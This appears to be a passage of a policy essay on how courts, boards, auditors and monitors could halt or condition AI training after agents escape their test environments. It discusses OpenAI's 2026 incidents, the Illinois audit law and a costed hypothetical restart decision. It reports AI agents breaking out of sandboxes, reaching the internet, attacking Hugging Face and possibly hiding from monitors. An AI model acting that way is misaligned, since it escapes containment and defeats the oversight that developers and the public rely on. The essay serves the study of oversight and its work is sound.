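An employee's concern may also fall outside what whistleblower laws cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Someone at OpenAI who saw the messages in May might have found them alarming without having reason to expect harm on that scale. She could instead have reported a violation of the company's published framework, but that would have helped only if the framework covered the test.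 California's general whistleblower law protects more kinds of employees, but it mostly covers suspected violations of the law, so both laws might fail to protect someone who reports a dangerous but lawful test.

SB 53's list of recipients includes neither METR nor a court-appointed monitor. Conversations like Korbak's with METR would therefore get little protection from the law, whatever the truth about his dismissal. A judge could fill this gap by ordering that any employee or contractor may give the monitor safety information, and that the developer may not punish them for it. The monitor would have to keep trade secrets confidential, which would remove much of the developer's reason for objecting.

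Anonymous reports can also reach the directors too slowly. If someone had made one on June 27, when OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the hacking evaluation, the directors might not have received it for up to three months. The agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks after that advice. An urgent report would have to reach someone who could stop the test that day.

### Employees who want limits from outside

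Some AI company employees don't see outside limits as an imposition. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand of them signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Wang, who was still at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing" for this, according to KJZZ.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Wang said 1,386 people had signed a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would imply a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The signatories were those who felt most strongly, so the letter can't show what the average employee thinks. Others may have agreed but not signed because they worried about their careers.

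People who ask the government to slow the entire industry may also not want a monitor in their own office. An engineer might support a limit that binds every developer but resent one that lets competitors pull ahead. But a monitor doesn't need the support of most of the staff. If one signatory on the right team told the monitor that a run had continued after a warning, the monitor could ask about it while there was still time to stop it.

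## Proposals for AI developers, tested on one training decision

A monitor who learns about a dangerous training run in time can stop it only if an order gives that power to the monitor or to someone the monitor can contact. Researchers have proposed several ways to get more information from AI developers, and some of these proposals would also let outsiders halt the work. Most would cover every large developer, including those that have done nothing wrong.

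### Supervisors, inspectors and auditors

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at any level and demand changes when they saw something worrying. A law would require companies to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. At first the supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's license.

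The main attraction of supervision is that supervisors can change what they examine as the technology changes. Wills admits that the same freedom could make their decisions arbitrary, and that they may defer too much to companies offering far higher salaries. Banks have also failed under supervision. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the spring of 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest banks ever to fail in the US.

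Nuclear power plants, by contrast, have inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission typically keeps two at each plant, according to KEYT. But *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a permanent office matters less than the right to see any record and a team that knows one company well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and British regulators generally supervise banks without stationing anyone inside them. AI developers also keep most of their evidence on computers, though an inspector in the building might hear an argument that nobody wrote down.

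Standing inspection also depends on political support. E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* describes staff proposals to reduce inspections at nuclear plants, though officials told KEYT that resident inspectors would stay.

A developer could adopt another proposal without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board. Such a team might have told OpenAI's safety committee that monitors weren't running during the July tests. Schuett warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the auditors must be skilled enough to recognize an ineffective practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses whether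 to use employees, who can keep secrets more easily, or outsiders, who are more independent.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

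- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and makes them less reliant on what the company tells them. The leading developers should reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A judge who relied on an audit today would therefore have to accept some risk that the developer had hidden something.

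Leicht's *Send Them In* comes closest to proposing a response to a particular violation. It would let the US government send independent evaluators into a developer after an incident and keep others there permanently. The evaluators would have no power of their own, but they could call an official who did. Because Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, he would start with phone calls from the White House, which he calls objectionable but probably the only option available. A call could stop a training run within an hour, but the developer would have no clear way to appeal, and the next official might not make the call.

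Under other plans, reviews would come too late to affect decisions about training. Google has proposed that developers submit models to an industry body for review up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation in June 2026, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that evaluators couldn't block a release under that plan.

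### What Illinois will require

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect in January 2027 and the annual audits begin in January 2028.

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year, whether or not it has broken any rule. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

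The developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, much as in Gujarat. The audit mainly tests whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that models get around oversight. But if the framework doesn't specify who may restart a run after an escape, the auditor may have no rule to check the restart against.

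Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but many escapes wouldn't qualify. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model to defeat its developer's monitoring also counts, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An escape in which an agent simply found an open network connection and did no harm might not count.

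Under the bill, a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The bill gives no official the power to halt a training run because it is dangerous.

### An agent gets out on Monday

Suppose a developer is eight weeks into a training run when an agent leaves its test environment and reaches the internet. Engineers stop the run within an hour, find the misconfigured server that let the agent out, and fix it by evening. Management wants to resume training on Tuesday.

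The figures in this case are illustrative. A week's pause costs $40 million, of which $25 million is for idle chips and $15 million is profit lost because the model comes out later. The run has produced 200,000 transcripts, and each takes 40 minutes to read. Twenty reviewers working 40 hours a week would need more than three years to read them all.

They therefore use software to pick out 2,000 suspicious transcripts, and add 300 at random from the rest to see what the software missed:

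2,300 transcripts × 40 minutes ≈ 1,530 hours.

That would take 20 people about two weeks, or six people more than six weeks. The reviewers would leave over 197,000 transcripts unread, so they couldn't rule out an earlier escape. Other people would have to test the repaired environment at the same time.

Suppose this work would cut the chance of another harmful escape from 5% to 1%. Such an escape would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $3 billion. By waiting two weeks, the company would spend $80 million to reduce its own expected loss by only $8 million:

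4% × $200 million = $8 million.

If it also counted the harm to other people, the reduction would be $128 million, and waiting would be worthwhile:

4% × $3.2 billion = $128 million.

Arlen and Kahan would expect a company to resist preventing this kind of violation, because the company gains from the risk, so the answer depends heavily on who decides.

| | Monitor who only reports | Board committee with a veto | Court order with conditions |
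|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence does a restart need? | None | Enough to satisfy the directors about the cause, the repair and any dissent | Proof that the developer has met each condition |
| Who decides? | Management | The committee | The monitor, or the judge if they disagree |
| How long does it take? | One day | Two days to two weeks | Three weeks, or four with a dispute |
| Who can appeal? | The monitor can complain to the authority | Managers can ask the directors to reconsider, but outsiders can't appeal | The developer or the authority |
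| Who bears the delay? | Almost nobody, but the public bears the risk | Shareholders | Shareholders, until the developer proves its case |

**A monitor who only reports** might ask for the logs on Monday and see the run resume on Tuesday. The model would then train for weeks before he finished reading them. He could still influence the decision if managers expected to answer for it to someone who could punish them. But they would have to fear a large penalty, because restarting immediately saves the company $80 million.

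**A board committee** can act much sooner, provided the run stays off until the directors approve restarting it. If the run can resume unless they object, managers may restart it before the committee meets. The directors could hear from the engineers on Wednesday, have internal auditors check the repair, and let safer parts of the work continue in the meantime, while a judge probably couldn't make such adjustments as quickly.

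However, directors who put shareholders first would make the same calculation as management, and on these numbers they should also vote to resume on Tuesday. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors are supposed to consider only the company's mission, which would favor waiting. At a company without that rule, a board veto might change little unless an order required directors to consider the danger to the public.

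**A court order** could bar a restart until the developer had met four conditions:

1. The developer reproduces the original escape and shows that the repair prevents it.
2. An outside team makes 300 attempts to get out of the repaired environment, and all of them fail.
3. The monitor triggers a false alarm at a time of his choosing, and the run stops within a minute.
4. The monitor confirms the results in writing.

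The developer would have to present this evidence as an argument that someone else could challenge. Engineers in other dangerous industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers their use in decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it.

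The second condition alone wouldn't prove much. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, an outside team would still have about a 22% chance of failing all 300 times. But a run with 10,000 agents, each making one such attempt, would produce about 50 escapes, so the alarm has to work even after the environment passes its test.

Two weeks of review and testing, followed by a week for the monitor to check the results, would cost $120 million, slightly less than the $128 million benefit. A week-long dispute before the judge would raise the cost to $160 million, so the order should give the judge only a day or two to rule. But if an escape could do $10 billion of harm to others, a ten-week pause would be worth its cost.

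The developer could appeal the order and ask a higher court to suspend it during the appeal, as Apple did without success. An appeal would probably last much longer than the pause, so a quick ruling from the original judge would be more useful. The cost of delay would give the developer a strong reason to finish what the order requires, as it did at Wells Fargo.

But the order would have to be in place before the agent escaped. California sued OpenAI 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and a pause of that length would cost this developer $720 million. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but only if somebody tells the authorities what happened and they can quickly show a legal basis for stopping the run.

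### OpenAI's own answer in September

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (It had announced the pause only on September 25.)

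During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. Some moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down runs. It also barred internet access during frontier training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports.

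This work shows that a developer can gather, in less than two weeks, much of the evidence a judge would want. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could use a difficult one. OpenAI explained its work on October 23, three weeks after it had resumed training (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)), so an outsider who found a weakness in the explanation could no longer affect the restart.

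### Limiting training as a penalty

An authority could also punish a developer by forbidding or limiting training for a fixed period. A six-month ban would cost the hypothetical developer about $1 billion, which might deter it and its competitors from taking similar risks. But a fine of the same size would deter them as well, and would probably disrupt the work of fewer employees who had no part in the violation. A ban that ended when the developer repaired its safeguards would reward it for making the repairs quickly, which neither a fixed ban nor a fine would do.

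A limit on training alone might also fail to remove the danger. The agent that escaped runs on a saved version of the model, which staff could keep using while training was paused. An order would need to cover internal use as well as training, as OpenAI's September pause did.

A fixed cap on the size of training runs gets weaker over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after one year a developer held to the cap could train a model that would originally have needed twice as much. The authority could lower the cap each year, but it would have to estimate the rate of progress, and the developer would know more about that.

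### Too few monitors and too many secrets

Very few organizations could do the monitor's job. Leicht thinks METR is the closest to being able to both investigate incidents and work permanently inside a developer, and that Apollo is moving toward that. If six developers each needed a team the size of the Federal Reserve's at a large bank, the teams would total 90 to 120 people.

An order against one developer needs far fewer people, but finding them in time would be difficult. In the hypothetical case, adding 14 reviewers to a team of six would shorten the review by more than four weeks and save about $180 million. Even at $10,000 a week each, the extra reviewers would cost only $280,000, but they would have to be qualified and available by Tuesday. An order could require the monitor to have them ready in advance, perhaps from several organizations, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits.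 Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, which would protect independence but worsen the shortage of qualified people.

Developers also reasonably fear that a monitor will expose their secrets. Wills notes that hackers could target supervisors with access to a company's information, and a list of ways out of a test environment would be valuable to an attacker. OpenAI's agents found flaws in open-source software that other organizations may use too, so publishing the details before anyone had fixed the flaws could have led to new attacks.

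The monitor can do most of this work without the developer's most valuable secrets, such as the training methods that competitors would most like to copy. He needs the logs, the settings of the monitoring system and the messages in which staff discussed the alert, including internal chats. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI's assessors can't read chats of this kind. The Illinois bill lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read sensitive material on its premises. A judge could impose similar rules, as long as the developer couldn't use them to slow the monitor down during a pause meant to last three weeks.

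### Rivals, outdated rules and the limits of an order

A developer under an order could lose ground to competitors. OpenAI paused some training in August and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. Monitoring could also slow a developer down. At the overhead given by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, a 50-day training run would take about 60 days on the same chips, so a competitor that skipped the monitoring could finish about ten days earlier.

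The developer has a weak claim to keep that advantage, because part of it came from omitting a safeguard. A three-week pause is also unlikely to decide the competition by itself. The objection is much stronger against a ban lasting many months, which could let a less careful company take the lead and might leave the public in more danger. General rules like those in Illinois would reduce this problem because they would also cover competitors. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the company wanted strong safety standards for the entire industry, and a tested court order could serve as a first draft of those standards.

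The order may also be out of date within months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to rules aimed at individual models because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

An order can avoid much of this by specifying the result instead of the method. Outsiders would have to attack whatever environment the developer was using that day, and the alarm would have to stop whatever run was in progress. The monitor could add new kinds of attack as agents became more capable. But a judge can punish a developer only for breaking a clear rule, so the monitor would have to describe the new tests to the developer in writing before using them and allow a short period for objections. The description would have to tell the developer what kind of test to expect, without enough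 detail to prepare only for that test.

Courts must also fit a remedy to the violation. A developer could fairly argue that one escape through a badly configured server doesn't justify letting a judge control all of its training. An order would be easier to defend if it applied only to runs with agents that could act on computers, took effect only after an escape, and expired after a set period without another escape. Evidence of repeated escapes would support broader terms.

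The judge in OpenAI's case may not know how large the violation was. California's attorney general says the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press. If the state wins, the judge could first order OpenAI to hand over its incident records for a monitor to examine. He could then decide whether one kind of test needs new limits or whether the problem extends to the company's training as a whole.
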